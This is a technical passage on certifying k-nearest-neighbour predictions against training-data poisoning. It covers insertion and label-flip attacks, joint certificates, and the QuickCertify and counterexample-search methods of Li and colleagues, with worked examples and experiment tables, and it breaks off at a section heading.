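k-NN always counts exactly k votes. The next-nearest example replaces a deleted neighbour, and an inserted example pushes out the farthest voter. One edit can therefore change the votes at several inputs in ways that do not depend only on the edited example's label.

The joint certificate fails when an attacker can insert examples. Suppose k = 5 and two inputs lie close together, the first with five nearest neighbours labelled A and the second with five labelled B. The attacker inserts three examples labelled C that are closer to both inputs than any existing example. These same three examples replace three As at the first input and three Bs at the second, so both predictions change to C by three votes to two.

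With the radius-neighbour classifier and the same ten voters, three replacements cannot overturn both predictions. Even after adding three Cs to both votes, the attacker must remove two As to overturn the first prediction and two Bs to overturn the second. That takes four removals, one more than three replacements allow.

The argument carries over to k-NN if the only allowed changes are deletions and label flips. Deleting or relabelling one example cannot push another out of the k nearest neighbours, so an input loses a vote for the winning label only when the example that supplies that vote is deleted or relabelled.

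### Joint certificates for other classifiers

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended joint certification to bagging. It uses an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, to choose which training examples to alter so that as many predictions as possible could change at once. No method that treats the individual classifiers as black boxes can give a better guarantee, but the problem is NP-hard. A faster method splits the test set into small parts, solves each part with the full number of alterations allowed, and adds up the results. Larger parts give better guarantees but take longer, and parts with a single input give the individual guarantees.

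Sabanayagam and colleagues compute exact joint guarantees against label flips for very wide neural networks. On a small social network of karate club members, flipping one label on which many predictions depend can cut the accuracy of a graph neural network by 50 per cent. For most of the networks they tested, worst-case accuracy levels off at intermediate budgets. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, their method is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples. That paper's own method is much faster but certifies one input at a time.

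### One insertion against many inputs

A lower bound on certified accuracy does not show how much damage the worst change would do. Vartanian et al. studied this damage for k-NN when an attacker inserts training examples. The attacker has a list of target inputs, such as a batch of spam messages, and wants the classifier to label as many of them as possible "legitimate". The attacker may insert a fixed number of examples with that label and any features.

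When k = 1, an attacker can trivially change the label of one target by inserting an example exactly on it, because that example becomes its nearest neighbour. With many targets, the attacker needs a single location that is closer to each target than its current nearest neighbour is. The locations that meet this condition for one target form a ball around it, and an example inserted inside the ball changes that target's label. The best location is therefore the one that lies in the most balls.

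Vartanian et al. prove that finding the largest number of targets that one insertion can change is NP-hard, even when k = 1 and all existing training examples have the same label. This result holds when the number of features can grow with the size of the problem. They extend it to any fixed number of insertions and any odd k.

The proof starts from a graph, which is a set of vertices, some of them joined by edges. Finding the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two is NP-hard. The construction gives each vertex its own feature and its own ball, which contains only locations where that feature is zero or more. Each edge also has a ball, which contains only locations where the features of its two vertices add up to less than zero, so no location can lie in an edge's ball and in the balls of both its vertices. Several targets share the centre of each edge ball, and a location outside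 that ball misses all of them, which is enough to ensure that the best location lies in every edge ball. The vertices whose balls also contain this location form the largest set with no edge between any two.

The same construction shows that computing certified accuracy exactly is NP-hard for 1-NN under a single insertion. If every target's existing label is correct, the insertion that changes the most labels also lowers accuracy the most. Checking a single prediction remains easy because it doesn't require finding a location that works for several inputs.

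The problem is no longer NP-hard in this sense when the number of features d is fixed. Vartanian et al. cite a 1995 algorithm whose running time grows as m^(d+1) for m balls. With 50 targets (m = 50), m^(d+1) is 125,000 for two features, but it has more than 1,300 digits for the 784 pixels of MNIST.

### Searching for damaging insertions

For larger problems, Vartanian et al. wrote a search program called CHOPPA. It looks for pairs of balls that overlap, then for groups of three with a common point, then four, and so on. If a group has no common point, neither does any larger group that contains it, so the program can skip those. Because it stores the best location found so far, a user can stop it at any time and still have an attack.

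To place several examples, a second program runs CHOPPA repeatedly and adds the best location each time. For k above 1, it may insert up to ⌈k/2⌉ copies at the same place, enough to win the vote at any target whose ball contains it. If every run of CHOPPA finishes, the attack changes at least

(1 − 1/e) / ⌈k/2⌉

of the number of targets that the best possible attack would change, where e is about 2.718. This is 63 per cent for k = 1 and 21 per cent for k = 5.

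Such a guarantee also limits what any other attacker could achieve. If the program changes 20 of 100 targets with k = 1, no attack with the same label and number of insertions can change more than 31. With k = 5, the limit would be 94, which is of little use. Vartanian et al. left open whether there is a bound that does not depend on k.

Their experiments show that one insertion can change many more predictions when there are many features. They drew up to 128 training examples and ten targets at random and computed the single insertion that would change the most predictions. With normally distributed data and Euclidean distance, it changed the predictions for an average of 27 per cent of the targets with two features, 53 per cent with eight and 100 per cent with 32. Going from 8 to 128 training examples cut the average from 37 to 20 per cent with two features but left it at 100 per cent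 with 32.

This is because two random points with 32 such features are typically about 8 units apart, but each is only about 5.7 units from the centre. An example inserted in the middle of the targets can therefore be closer to all of them than their existing neighbours are.

On real data, Vartanian et al. tested 1-NN with 10,000 training images from MNIST and with 6,000 smartphone-sensor recordings of daily activities. Each attacker had 50 targets. Ten insertions, or 0.1 per cent of the MNIST training set, changed the predicted label of more than half of these targets. The search ran for at most one minute per insertion, so stronger attacks may exist.

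Reducing the number of features made the attacks less effective. On MNIST, the attacks' success fell by 12 to 26 per cent when the 784 pixels were compressed to 32 features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The error rate rose only from 10.2 to 10.3 per cent. On the activity data, success fell by only 8 to 11 per cent, and the error rate rose from 8.7 to 11.1 per cent. These results show that one particular attack did worse, which is weaker evidence of stability than a certificate.

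### Approximating the worst label flips

Label flips are easier to analyse because they leave every example where it is. With two labels and k = 1, a program can find the worst flips by counting. Each test prediction depends on the label of one training example, so the program counts the correct predictions each flip would make wrong and subtracts the wrong ones it would correct. The worst n flips are those with the largest differences.

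With k = 3, the flips interact. Overturning a 3–0 vote takes two of them, so a flip that does nothing alone may matter in combination with another. Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, give an algorithm for this problem with two labels and any odd k. For N test inputs and a chosen tolerance ε, it finds a set of at most n flips that causes, on average over its random choices, at least

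OPT − εN

errors, where OPT is the largest number that any n flips could cause. With 1,000 test inputs and ε = 0.05, the result is on average within 50 errors of the worst case. The average number of errors therefore determines certified accuracy under label flips to within 5 percentage points. If the worst flips would cause only 30 errors, however, the algorithm may find none of them.

The algorithm divides the data into small clusters and solves each one separately:

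1. Divide the space at random into regions, making them smaller where training examples are dense and larger where they are sparse.
2. In each region, try every possible set of label flips and record the most errors that one flip, two flips and so on can cause.
3. Combine the regions one at a time, working out the best way to share the n flips among them.

For the third step, suppose there are three flips to share between two regions. In the first region, one flip causes no errors, and two or three flips cause four errors. In the second region, one or two flips cause one error, and three flips cause three errors. Using two flips in the first region and one in the second causes the most errors, five in total.

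This works only if most inputs lie in the same region as all their neighbours, since the second step doesn't count votes from outside. A fixed grid might cut through a dense group of inputs and separate many of them from their neighbours. With random boundaries, the chance of separating an input from any one of its k neighbours is at most ε/k, so the chance of separating it from at least one is at most ε. On average, the division separates at most εN inputs from a neighbour, which gives the error term.

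The regions must also be small enough for the second step. Each region's width is at most a certain multiple of the distance from its points to their k-th nearest neighbour, and only a limited number of examples can fit in a space of that size. The limit depends on d, k and ε but not on the size of the training set.

The running time is

(n_T + N) × 2^(2^O(d + k/ε)),

where O hides a constant factor. For fixed d, k and ε, it grows only in proportion to the amount of data. But the other factor is doubly exponential, and it grows with k and with the precision required as well as with the number of features. Even with two features, k = 3, ε = 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, it is 2^(2^32), a number with about 1.3 billion digits.

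## Proving stability when k is tuned on the training data

When k is fixed, counting votes determines exactly whether a prediction is stable, but most users choose k by cross-validation. Deleting training examples can then change a prediction by changing k, even if none of the deleted examples voted.

### How a distant example can change the label

Consider nine training examples with one feature and two labels:

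| Position | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 99 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | B | B | A | A | A | A | B | A | A |

The input x is at 7. Its nearest neighbour is the B at 6, followed by the As at 9, 10 and 11. With k = 1 the prediction is B, and with k = 3 it is A by two votes to one.

Suppose leave-one-out cross-validation chooses between these two values of k, predicting each example from the other eight. With k = 1 it makes four errors, at 6, 99, 100 and 101. With k = 3 it makes three, at 0, 6 and 100. It therefore picks k = 3, and x gets the label A.

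The B at 100 looks like a labelling mistake. With k = 1 it causes errors at 99 and 101, while with k = 3 the As around it outvote it. If it is deleted, k = 1 makes one error in eight, at 6, and k = 3 makes two, at 0 and 6, so cross-validation picks k = 1 and the label of x changes to B. The deleted example was 93 units away from x and had no vote, so its influence was indirect, through the choice of k.

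With k fixed at 3, the deletion count certifies the same prediction for n = 1. If any of the three voters is deleted, the A at 11 replaces it and A still has at least two votes. The certificate is correct for 3-nearest-neighbour classification, but a verifier that issued it when k is tuned on the training data would be unsound.

A certificate for fixed k remains valid if the engineer chose k without using T, for instance by convention or from a separate dataset. If the engineer tuned k once on T and then froze it, the certificate covers future deletions, because nobody will tune k again, but not bad examples that were already in T, because they may have influenced the choice of k. For example, if an attacker planted the B at 100, the clean data would have led to k = 1 and the label B.

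### Replacing removal sets with label counts

A proof for the whole procedure must cover every training set in Δ_n(T), each with its own tuned k. Li and colleagues make this manageable with abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. NAVe uses the same technique to handle changes to the input.

Here, the analysis describes each removal set (a set of examples that someone might delete) only by its label count, the number of examples it has with each label. Suppose an input has three neighbours, x₁ and x₂ with label A and x₃ with label B. There are six ways to delete some but not all of them, and these have only four different label counts:

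| Label count | Removal sets |
|---|---|
| One A | {x₁}, {x₂} |
| One B | {x₃} |
| Two As | {x₁, x₂} |
| One A and one B | {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} |

The saving grows quickly with n. For Digits with n = 16, there are roughly 9.8 × 10³⁷ removal sets, but at most 5,311,734 different combinations of how many examples are removed from each label. A program can skip most of these combinations too, because removing examples with the winning label does the most to change the prediction.

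For a single vote with fixed k, the label counts of the deleted examples are enough, because after deleting i of the k + i nearest examples, the new vote depends only on the labels of those i examples. In cross-validation, however, one deletion can affect many votes. For example, x₁ may be a neighbour of one held-out example and x₂ a neighbour of another, but deleting either one gives the same label count, "one A". We therefore can't determine from label counts alone whether two predictions would change under the same deletion or only under different ones.

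### Bounding the error of each candidate k

In 2022, Li and colleagues presented the first sound method for proving that a k-NN prediction is stable when k is tuned. It computes a range for the cross-validation error of each candidate k and discards the candidates that cannot win:

1. For one candidate k, take each held-out example in turn. Check whether deleting up to n training examples could make its prediction wrong, and whether doing so could make it right.
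2. Count the held-out examples whose prediction may be wrong to get an upper bound on the error rate. Count those whose prediction is certain to be wrong to get a lower bound.
3. Repeat this for every candidate k and find the smallest upper bound.
4. Discard every candidate whose lower bound is above that value.
5. For each remaining k, check that x keeps its original label after the worst n deletions. Certify the prediction if it does so for all of them, and otherwise return "unknown".

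For each i up to n, both checks in step 1 take the k + i nearest examples and remove i of them. To make a correct prediction wrong, the program removes neighbours with the correct label, as in the deletion count for x. To make a wrong prediction right, it removes neighbours with other labels.

With three or more labels, it may have to remove examples with several different labels. Suppose k = 7, the correct label is C, the seven nearest examples are three As, three Bs and a C, and the next two are Cs. Deleting one A and one B brings in both of those Cs, and C wins with three votes against two each for A and B. Deleting two As instead leaves B and C tied at three.

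A deletion can also remove a held-out example itself, which changes the size of its fold. Suppose a fold has m examples, more than n, of which u may be wrong and w are certain to be wrong. The error rate is lowest if the deletions remove wrong predictions and highest if they remove right ones. It therefore always lies between

max(0, w − n) / (m − n) and min(1, u / (m − n)).

These bounds are safe but pessimistic when there are several folds, because they allow n deletions in each one.

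Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, set out the same scheme for label flips and illustrate step 4 with four candidates:

| Candidate | Lower bound on error | Upper bound on error | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| k₂ | 10% | 30% | Yes |
| k₃ | 30% | 40% | No |
| k₄ | 30% | 50% | No |

The smallest upper bound, k₁'s 20 per cent, is the cut-off. Under any change within the budget, k₁ has an error rate of at most 20 per cent, while k₃ and k₄ have at least 30 per cent, so cross-validation can never choose k₃ or k₄. The method keeps a candidate whose lower bound equals the cut-off, so the result does not depend on how the program breaks ties between values of k.

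### Where the error bounds lose precision

For the nine training examples above and n = 1, the method gives:

| Candidate | Errors now | Certain to be wrong | May be wrong | Error bounds | Label of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1/8 to 6/8 | B |
| k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2/8 to 6/8 | A |

These bounds treat the nine single-example folds as one group. The method cannot discard either candidate, and the two give x different labels, so it returns "unknown". The prediction is unstable, but the method cannot prove that.

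The upper bound for k = 1 is higher than the true worst case. Only deleting the example at 6 makes the prediction at 0 wrong, and only deleting the example at 101 makes the prediction at 103 wrong, so one deletion cannot cause both errors. Trying all nine deletions shows that k = 1 never makes more than four errors in eight predictions.

This loss of precision can prevent the method from certifying a stable prediction. If we add two more copies of the last four examples, one at 199 to 203 and one at 299 to 303, k = 3 makes 5 errors in 17 and k = 1 makes 10. After any single deletion, k = 3 still makes at least three fewer errors than k = 1, so cross-validation always chooses k = 3. With k = 3, no single deletion changes the label of x, so the prediction is stable for n = 1.

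The method nevertheless returns "unknown". Deleting the B in one of the distant groups corrects two predictions for k = 1. The lower bound allows for these corrections in all three groups at once, although one deletion can correct predictions in only one group. The lower bound for k = 1 is therefore 3/16, below the upper bound of 8/16 for k = 3, so the method keeps k = 1 as a candidate, and k = 1 labels x as B.

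Certified accuracy becomes less precise in the same way when a program checks each test input separately. Here the held-out examples take the place of the test inputs.

### QuickCertify skips the tuning

Li and colleagues' 2023 program begins with a simpler test, called QuickCertify. It assumes that tuning could select any candidate value of k, instead of working out which ones it could select. For each candidate k, it takes the k + n nearest examples to x, removes n with the winning label, and checks that this label still wins. It also checks that the winning label is the same for every candidate. If either check fails for any candidate, QuickCertify gives no proof, and the program searches for a deletion that overturns the prediction.

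Both checks reduce to one condition on the sorted list of neighbours. Let c_l(m) again be the number of examples with label l among the m nearest, and let y be the predicted label. If y loses ties, QuickCertify succeeds exactly when

c_y(k + n) − c_l(k + n) > n

for every other label l and every candidate k. A program can check this by moving outwards through the list once, keeping count of each label.

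Suppose n = 1, the candidates are k = 1 and k = 3, and the four nearest examples are labelled A, A, A and B, in order of distance. For k = 1, the two nearest examples are both As, so the nearest is still an A after one deletion. For k = 3, deleting an A from the four nearest leaves A, A and B, so A wins by two votes to one. QuickCertify therefore certifies the prediction regardless of the rest of the training set.

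To see why the test is sound, take any training set T′ formed by at most n deletions, and let k′ be the value that cross-validation chooses for it. The voters are the k′ + i nearest examples in the original training set, minus the i of them that were deleted, for some i up to n. QuickCertify has checked that y wins for k′ after the worst n deletions, and fewer deletions can't make the result worse for y, so the prediction from T′ is y. The argument requires only that k′ is one of the candidates, so it would hold even if an attacker chose k′ directly.

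### A stable prediction that QuickCertify leaves undecided

QuickCertify can fail because of a k that cross-validation would never choose. Consider twelve training examples in four groups of three:

| Positions | 0, 1, 2 | 10, 11, 12 | 20, 21, 22 | 30, 31, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A | B | A | B |

The input x is at 9, the candidates are k = 1 and k = 5, and n = 1. Each example is again its own fold. With k = 1, cross-validation makes no errors, even after any single deletion, because every group still has at least two members. With k = 5, each example has two neighbours with its own label and three with the other, so all twelve predictions are wrong.

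Cross-validation therefore always chooses k = 1. The nearest examples to x are the three Bs at 10, 11 and 12, so x keeps the label B after any single deletion.

QuickCertify must also check k = 5. The six nearest examples to x are three Bs and then three As. Deleting a B leaves two Bs and three As, so the label would change and QuickCertify gives no proof.

The 2022 method does certify this prediction. The upper bound on the error for k = 1 is zero. For k = 5, any single deletion leaves at least five of the six examples in the two middle groups misclassified, so the lower bound on the error is 5/11. The method therefore discards k = 5 and only has to check k = 1, for which the two nearest examples are both Bs.

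### Precision and cost

Given the same candidates and the same vote check, the 2022 method certifies every prediction that QuickCertify does, because it checks only values of k that QuickCertify also checks. It can certify more only when the error bounds rule out a candidate that fails the vote check.

The condition is often hardest to satisfy for small candidate values of k. For k = 1, all n + 1 nearest examples must have the same label. For k = 5 and two labels, up to two of the n + 5 nearest may have the other label. Li and colleagues included k = 1 in their experiments, so with n = 180 on MNIST, QuickCertify could succeed only if the 181 nearest images all showed the same digit.

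Even so, it certified 75 per cent of the MNIST predictions, the same share as the 2022 method. This is probably because small values of k predict handwritten digits well, so the error bounds cannot rule them out and both methods face the same strict condition.

QuickCertify takes much less computation than the 2022 method for a single prediction. It computes the distances from x to the training examples and counts the nearest labels, which often takes less than a second even on large datasets. The 2022 method analyses every held-out example for every candidate k. With 60,000 training images and the 6,000 candidates of the 2023 experiments, that is 360 million combinations, although a program can reuse each example's sorted list of neighbours for all the candidates. Li and colleagues reported running times of 16 minutes for MNIST and 25 minutes for CIFAR10.

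The error bounds depend on the training set and the change budget but not on the test input x, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every input. The time this takes matters less to someone checking thousands of predictions.

### Dependence on the folds

A QuickCertify proof covers every candidate k, so it remains valid even if cross-validation selects a different one. The engineer can divide the data again after a deletion, use five folds instead of ten, or switch to a different measure of error without invalidating the proof.

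The 2022 method's bounds apply to one division of the data into folds. A new division changes which examples are available to predict each held-out example, so the error rate may fall outside the bounds. The certificate therefore assumes that every remaining example stays in its original fold.

Ordinary software may not satisfy this assumption. If a program cuts the list of records into ten consecutive blocks, deleting a record near the start shifts all the later ones, and some move into a different block. Using the same random seed may not help, because shuffling a shorter list can produce a quite different order. Assigning each record to a fold with a hash of its contents, as in the tie-breaking rule of Jia and colleagues, avoids the problem. The problem also does not arise with one record per fold, as in the small examples above, because only one division is possible.

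When the bad examples are already in T, a certificate compares the current prediction with the one that the clean data would give if the clean examples stayed in their current folds. Someone who had collected only the clean data might have divided them differently, but assigning folds by hash would have produced the same division.

### Dependence on the candidate values of k

Both methods cover only the values of k on their candidate list, and that list may depend on the training data. If it runs from 1 to a tenth of the size of the training set, as in the 2023 experiments, it has 161 values for Digits but 160 after 16 deletions. The shorter list does not affect QuickCertify, because it has already checked all the values that remain.

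Deletions can affect the 2022 method if they change the list of candidate values of k. Suppose k = 161 has the smallest upper bound and therefore sets the cut-off. If the deletions remove 161 from the list, tuning might select a candidate that the method discarded. The engineer can prevent this by keeping the list fixed, or by calculating the cut-off only from candidates that remain available after every allowed deletion.

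Adding a candidate k never yields more certificates from QuickCertify, because it adds another condition to satisfy. It can yield more from the 2022 method, because a new candidate with a low upper bound may rule out others. An engineer who leaves out k = 1 and k = 3 before looking at the data may therefore get more certificates from QuickCertify, but risks excluding the most accurate k.

Some engineers also use cross-validation to choose the distance measure or the vote weights. A certificate for k alone does not cover those choices. Li and colleagues point out that their method of bounding cross-validation can be applied to other systems that use it. To cover several k-NN settings, a verifier would have to treat every combination of settings as a candidate, with its own neighbour order and vote check.

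## Searching for a training change that overturns the prediction

When QuickCertify fails, the prediction may be stable or unstable. It fails on the stable prediction for x = 9 in the four groups of As and Bs, and on the unstable prediction for x = 7, which changes if the B at 100 is removed. So Li and colleagues' 2023 program then searches for a removal set that changes the label. If it finds one, it reports the prediction as falsified and lists the examples in the set.

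To check a counterexample, a user deletes the listed examples, retunes k on the rest with every example in its original fold, and compares the new predicted label with the original one. A counterexample also puts an upper limit on the change budget n. If five deletions change the prediction, it is stable for n = 4 at most.

A counterexample does not show that anyone corrupted the data or that the prediction is wrong. Suppose a user suspects that up to five training examples are bad, and the program lists five whose removal changes the label. If the user checks them and finds that all five are genuine, removing them does not give the clean training set. Removing a different set might, so the user would have to search again with those five examples protected from deletion.

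### How many nearby examples have to go

For each candidate k, the program finds m_k, the smallest number of deletions near x that makes k-NN with that k return a label other than the original prediction. For the k that tuning originally chose, m_k is the deletion count from the section on fixed k. For any other k, m_k may be different, and it is zero if that k already gives x another label.

The program finds m_k by the same binary search as for fixed k. This works because, if deleting i of the k + i nearest examples changes the label, then also deleting the next j − i examples leaves the same k voters, so these j deletions also change the label.

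In an example from Li and colleagues, k = 2, n = 5, the original prediction is A, and the five nearest examples have the labels A A B B A. The program starts with the range 0 to 6, where 6 means that the budget is too small, and makes three checks:

1. Three deletions: removing the three As from the five nearest examples leaves two Bs. The label changes, so m_k is at most 3.
2. One deletion: removing an A from the three nearest examples leaves one A and one B. The program counts this tie as a change, so m_k is at most 1.
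3. No deletions: the two nearest examples are both As. The label stays the same, so m_k is 1.

If A won ties, m_k would be 2.

### Which removal sets are left to try

If a removal set changes the prediction and tuning on the remaining data chooses k, the set must contain at least m_k of the k + n examples nearest to x. The program can skip any removal set that fails this condition for every candidate k. The sets it keeps may also include distant examples, because deleting those can affect which k tuning chooses.

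For k = 3 and n = 2 on Digits, with its 1,617 training examples, the number of sets left depends on m_k as follows:

| m_k | Removal sets to try |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 8,075 |
| 0 | 1,308,153 |

If m_k is 2, both deleted examples must be among the five nearest, and there are ten ways to choose them. If m_k is 1, the second deleted example can come from anywhere in the training set.

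The program combines the lists for all candidates. For each removal set, it tunes k on the remaining examples and predicts the label of x, stopping as soon as the label changes. If no set changes the label, it certifies the prediction. If it runs out of time first, it returns "unknown".

The list always contains at least one set when the search begins, because QuickCertify would have succeeded if m_k were greater than n for every candidate. The search must try every set on the list to prove that the prediction is stable, but it can stop as soon as one changes the label. For x = 9 in the four groups, the list contains six single deletions. None of them changes the label, so the search certifies a prediction that QuickCertify could not.

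### A small search

The nine training examples are again Bs at 0, 6 and 100 and As at 9, 10, 11, 99, 101 and 103. The candidates are k = 1 and k = 3, and each example is its own fold. The new input is at 8.2, and n = 2. Its five nearest examples, in order, are at 9 (A), 10 (A), 6 (B), 11 (A) and 0 (B). Tuning chooses k = 3, so the prediction is A.

For both candidates, m_k is 2. Any counterexample must therefore delete two of the five nearest examples, which leaves 10 removal sets to try out of 45. Seven of the ten leave A as the winner for both values of k. The other three each delete two As:

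| Deleted examples | Label with k = 1 | Label with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | B | B |
| 9 and 11 | A | B |
| 10 and 11 | A | B |

Deleting the examples at 9 and 10 changes the prediction whichever value of k tuning selects. For the other two sets, the program has to tune k to determine whether the prediction changes. In both cases, k = 3 makes four errors on the seven remaining examples and k = 1 makes five, so tuning selects k = 3 and the label changes to B.

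The search order can matter a great deal when the list is long, but the published algorithm does not specify one. A natural choice is to start by deleting the nearest examples with the predicted label, as Su and colleagues do for fixed k. Here that would find a counterexample on the first attempt.

### Updating cross-validation instead of repeating it

A full cross-validation for every removal set would take far too long on a large dataset. The program of Li and colleagues runs it once on the original training set and records, for each candidate k, which held-out examples get the wrong label. For each removal set, it then makes three updates to these error lists:

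- It takes out the deleted examples.
- It takes out any example whose prediction has become correct.
- It adds any example whose prediction has become wrong.

The program recounts votes only where the result could have changed. It skips a held-out example if none of the deleted examples is among its k_max nearest neighbours, where k_max is the largest candidate value of k. It also skips the example if QuickCertify proves that no set of n deletions can change its prediction.

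For example, when the B at 100 is deleted from the nine training examples, the program recounts 6 votes instead of 16, because the deleted example is among the three nearest neighbours only of the examples at 99, 101 and 103. The program removes the examples at 99 and 101 from the error list for k = 1, and the other recounts don't change any predictions.

The neighbour test saves less work when the budget is large. The candidate values of k in the experiments go up to a tenth of the training set size, so on average a deleted example is among the k_max nearest neighbours of about a tenth of the held-out examples. If 16 deletions are scattered at random, over 80 per cent of held-out examples lose at least one such neighbour. QuickCertify then does most of the filtering. With n = 180 it certified 75 per cent of the MNIST test images, and it probably certifies a similar share of the held-out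 training images.

k-NN regression, which predicts the average of the neighbours' values, has a simpler shortcut. *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression* (2024) shows that the leave-one-out error can be computed from one run of (k + 1)-NN on the training data. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so its own value makes up 1/(k + 1) of the average, and its error is k/(k + 1) of its leave-one-out error. Multiplying the mean squared error by (k + 1)²/k² therefore gives the leave-one-out mean squared error. Classification has no such constant factor, because removing an example's own vote changes the winner in some cases and not in others.

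### When another k already gives a different label

If some candidate k gives x a different label before any deletion, then m_k = 0 and the program cannot rule out any removal sets. For example, the input at 7 gets label B with k = 1 but label A with the tuned k = 3. With n = 1 there are only nine deletions to try, but on Digits with n = 16 the program would have to search the same infeasibly long list of removal sets as enumeration.

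If the deletions leave the examples around x untouched, every candidate k gives x the same label as before. Indirect influence alone can therefore overturn the prediction only if tuning switches to a candidate that already gave x a different label. In one of the figures Li and colleagues use to illustrate a failure of QuickCertify, k = 1 and k = 3 disagree in this way, but they describe the case as rare and report that it never occurred in their experiments.

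Taken literally, that is hard to believe, because the candidate values of k for CIFAR10 ran from 1 to 5,000. If they had all given the same prediction for every test image, they would all have had the same test accuracy. But Jia and colleagues, using a different distance measure, found that accuracy on CIFAR10 depends on k. Perhaps the program tried the candidates one at a time and found a counterexample before it reached one that gave a different prediction. If the report is literally true, every counterexample in the experiments included at least one deletion near x, and a change in k alone never overturned a prediction.

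The error bounds from the 2022 method could shorten the search. If they show that no set of n deletions can make tuning select a given k, the program can skip that k, even if its m_k is zero.

### How the experiments worked

Li and colleagues compared the new program with enumeration, the vote-margin formula of Jia and colleagues, and their own 2022 method. They used six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Test inputs | Labels | Features |
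|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Flower species | 135 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Digits | Handwritten digits | 1,617 | 180 | 10 | 64 |
| HAR | Activities, from smartphone sensors | 9,784 | 515 | 6 | 561 |
| Letter | Letters of the alphabet | 18,999 | 1,000 | 26 | 16 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 36 |
| CIFAR10 | Colour photographs | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 288 |

The experiments corrupted a training set by inserting a random number of copies of existing examples, up to n, with random changes to their features and labels. An attacker targeting a particular test input would place the bad examples near it, which would probably leave fewer stable predictions than these experiments found. A falsified prediction may also have nothing to do with the inserted examples, because the program can delete any examples from the training set.

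Enumeration had two hours per test input and the other methods had 30 minutes, all on a single processor thread.

### Small budgets

The table gives, in order, the number of predictions each method showed to be stable, showed to be unstable, and left undecided. Times are averages per test input.

| Dataset and budget | Enumeration | Jia and colleagues | 2022 method | 2023 program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
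| Iris, n = 1 | 15, 0, 0 (49 s) | 0, 0, 15 | 14, 0, 1 | 15, 0, 0 (1 s) |
| Iris, n = 2 | 14, 1, 0 (3,086 s) | 0, 0, 15 | 13, 0, 2 | 14, 1, 0 (5 s) |
| Iris, n = 3 | 0, 1, 14 (6,721 s) | 0, 0, 15 | 11, 0, 4 | 13, 1, 1 (120 s) |
| Digits, n = 1 | 0, 1, 179 (7,168 s) | 170, 0, 10 | 172, 0, 8 | 179, 1, 0 (3 s) |

On Iris with n = 2, the 2023 program reached the same conclusions as enumeration and was about 600 times faster. (The paper's text reports 11 certificates for the 2022 method at n = 2, but its table gives 13 for n = 2 and 11 for n = 3.) With n = 3 there are 410,175 removal sets, so enumeration, at about three sets a second, would take about 38 hours to check one stable prediction.

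The 2023 program's average of 120 seconds for n = 3 is misleading. The 15 inputs took 1,800 seconds in total, which is the time limit for one input, so the single undecided prediction must account for almost all of that time.

Search also proved some predictions stable at these budgets. On Digits with n = 1, the 2023 program certified seven more predictions than the 2022 method. When the candidates go up to k = 161 and no m_k is zero, the list contains at most 162 single deletions, which a program can check quickly.

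The slides on the 2022 method report 96.1 per cent accuracy on Digits with n = 1, although the method certified only 172 of 180 predictions (95.6 per cent). The two figures are consistent if an "unknown" for the one unstable prediction counts as correct. This accuracy measures how well the method identifies stable predictions, but a user who gets an "unknown" can't tell whether the prediction is stable.

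### Larger budgets

The table below gives the results for budgets between 0.3 and 1 per cent of the training set. The last two columns give the share of predictions that the earlier methods left undecided.

| Dataset and budget | Stable | Unstable | Undecided | Average time | Undecided, 2022 method | Undecided, Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, n = 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 s | 19.4% | 100% |
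| HAR, n = 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 21 s | 28.3% | 100% |
| Letter, n = 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 s | 94.5% | 100% |
| MNIST, n = 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 s | 25.0% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR10, n = 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 s | 64.0% | 90.0% |

The published shares for HAR add up to 99.4 per cent, so at least one of them is slightly off.

Because the 2022 method is sound, every prediction that the 2023 program falsified must be one that the earlier method left undecided. The falsified predictions make up 92 per cent of the undecided ones on MNIST, about 95 per cent on HAR, 98 per cent on Digits, and practically 100 per cent on Letter and CIFAR10. The 2022 method had therefore already certified almost every stable prediction on these datasets, although its error bounds can be very loose in constructed examples.

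The 2023 program certified hardly any more predictions than the 2022 method. The certified share was the same on MNIST and CIFAR10, 0.1 percentage points higher on HAR and Letter, and 0.6 points lower on Digits, a difference of one prediction out of 180. On Digits, the 2022 method probably ruled out a troublesome k, while the 2023 program's search ran out of time.

Proving stability by checking every removal set is rarely feasible at these budgets. For k = 161 and n = 16 on Digits, there are about 2 × 10²² such sets even if all 16 deletions must come from the 177 nearest examples. Finding a counterexample is much easier, because a large budget usually allows many of them.

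This also explains why, oddly, fewer MNIST predictions were left undecided with a larger budget. With n = 1, QuickCertify certified 90 per cent of predictions, and the search falsified none of the other 10 per cent, leaving them all undecided. With n = 180, only 2 per cent were undecided, because the larger budget made more predictions unstable and so easier to settle.

Most of the average time on MNIST comes from the undecided cases. If the program runs for the full 30 minutes on 2 per cent of inputs, those inputs account for 36 of the 47 seconds. CIFAR10 had no undecided cases, but the program still took about 15 minutes for each prediction it falsified, assuming that the quick proofs took about a second. At an average of 558 seconds per image, checking all 10,000 test images on one thread would take about 65 days. A user with that many inputs could run the 2022 method first and then run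 the search only on the predictions that matter most.

### Why so few Letter predictions are stable

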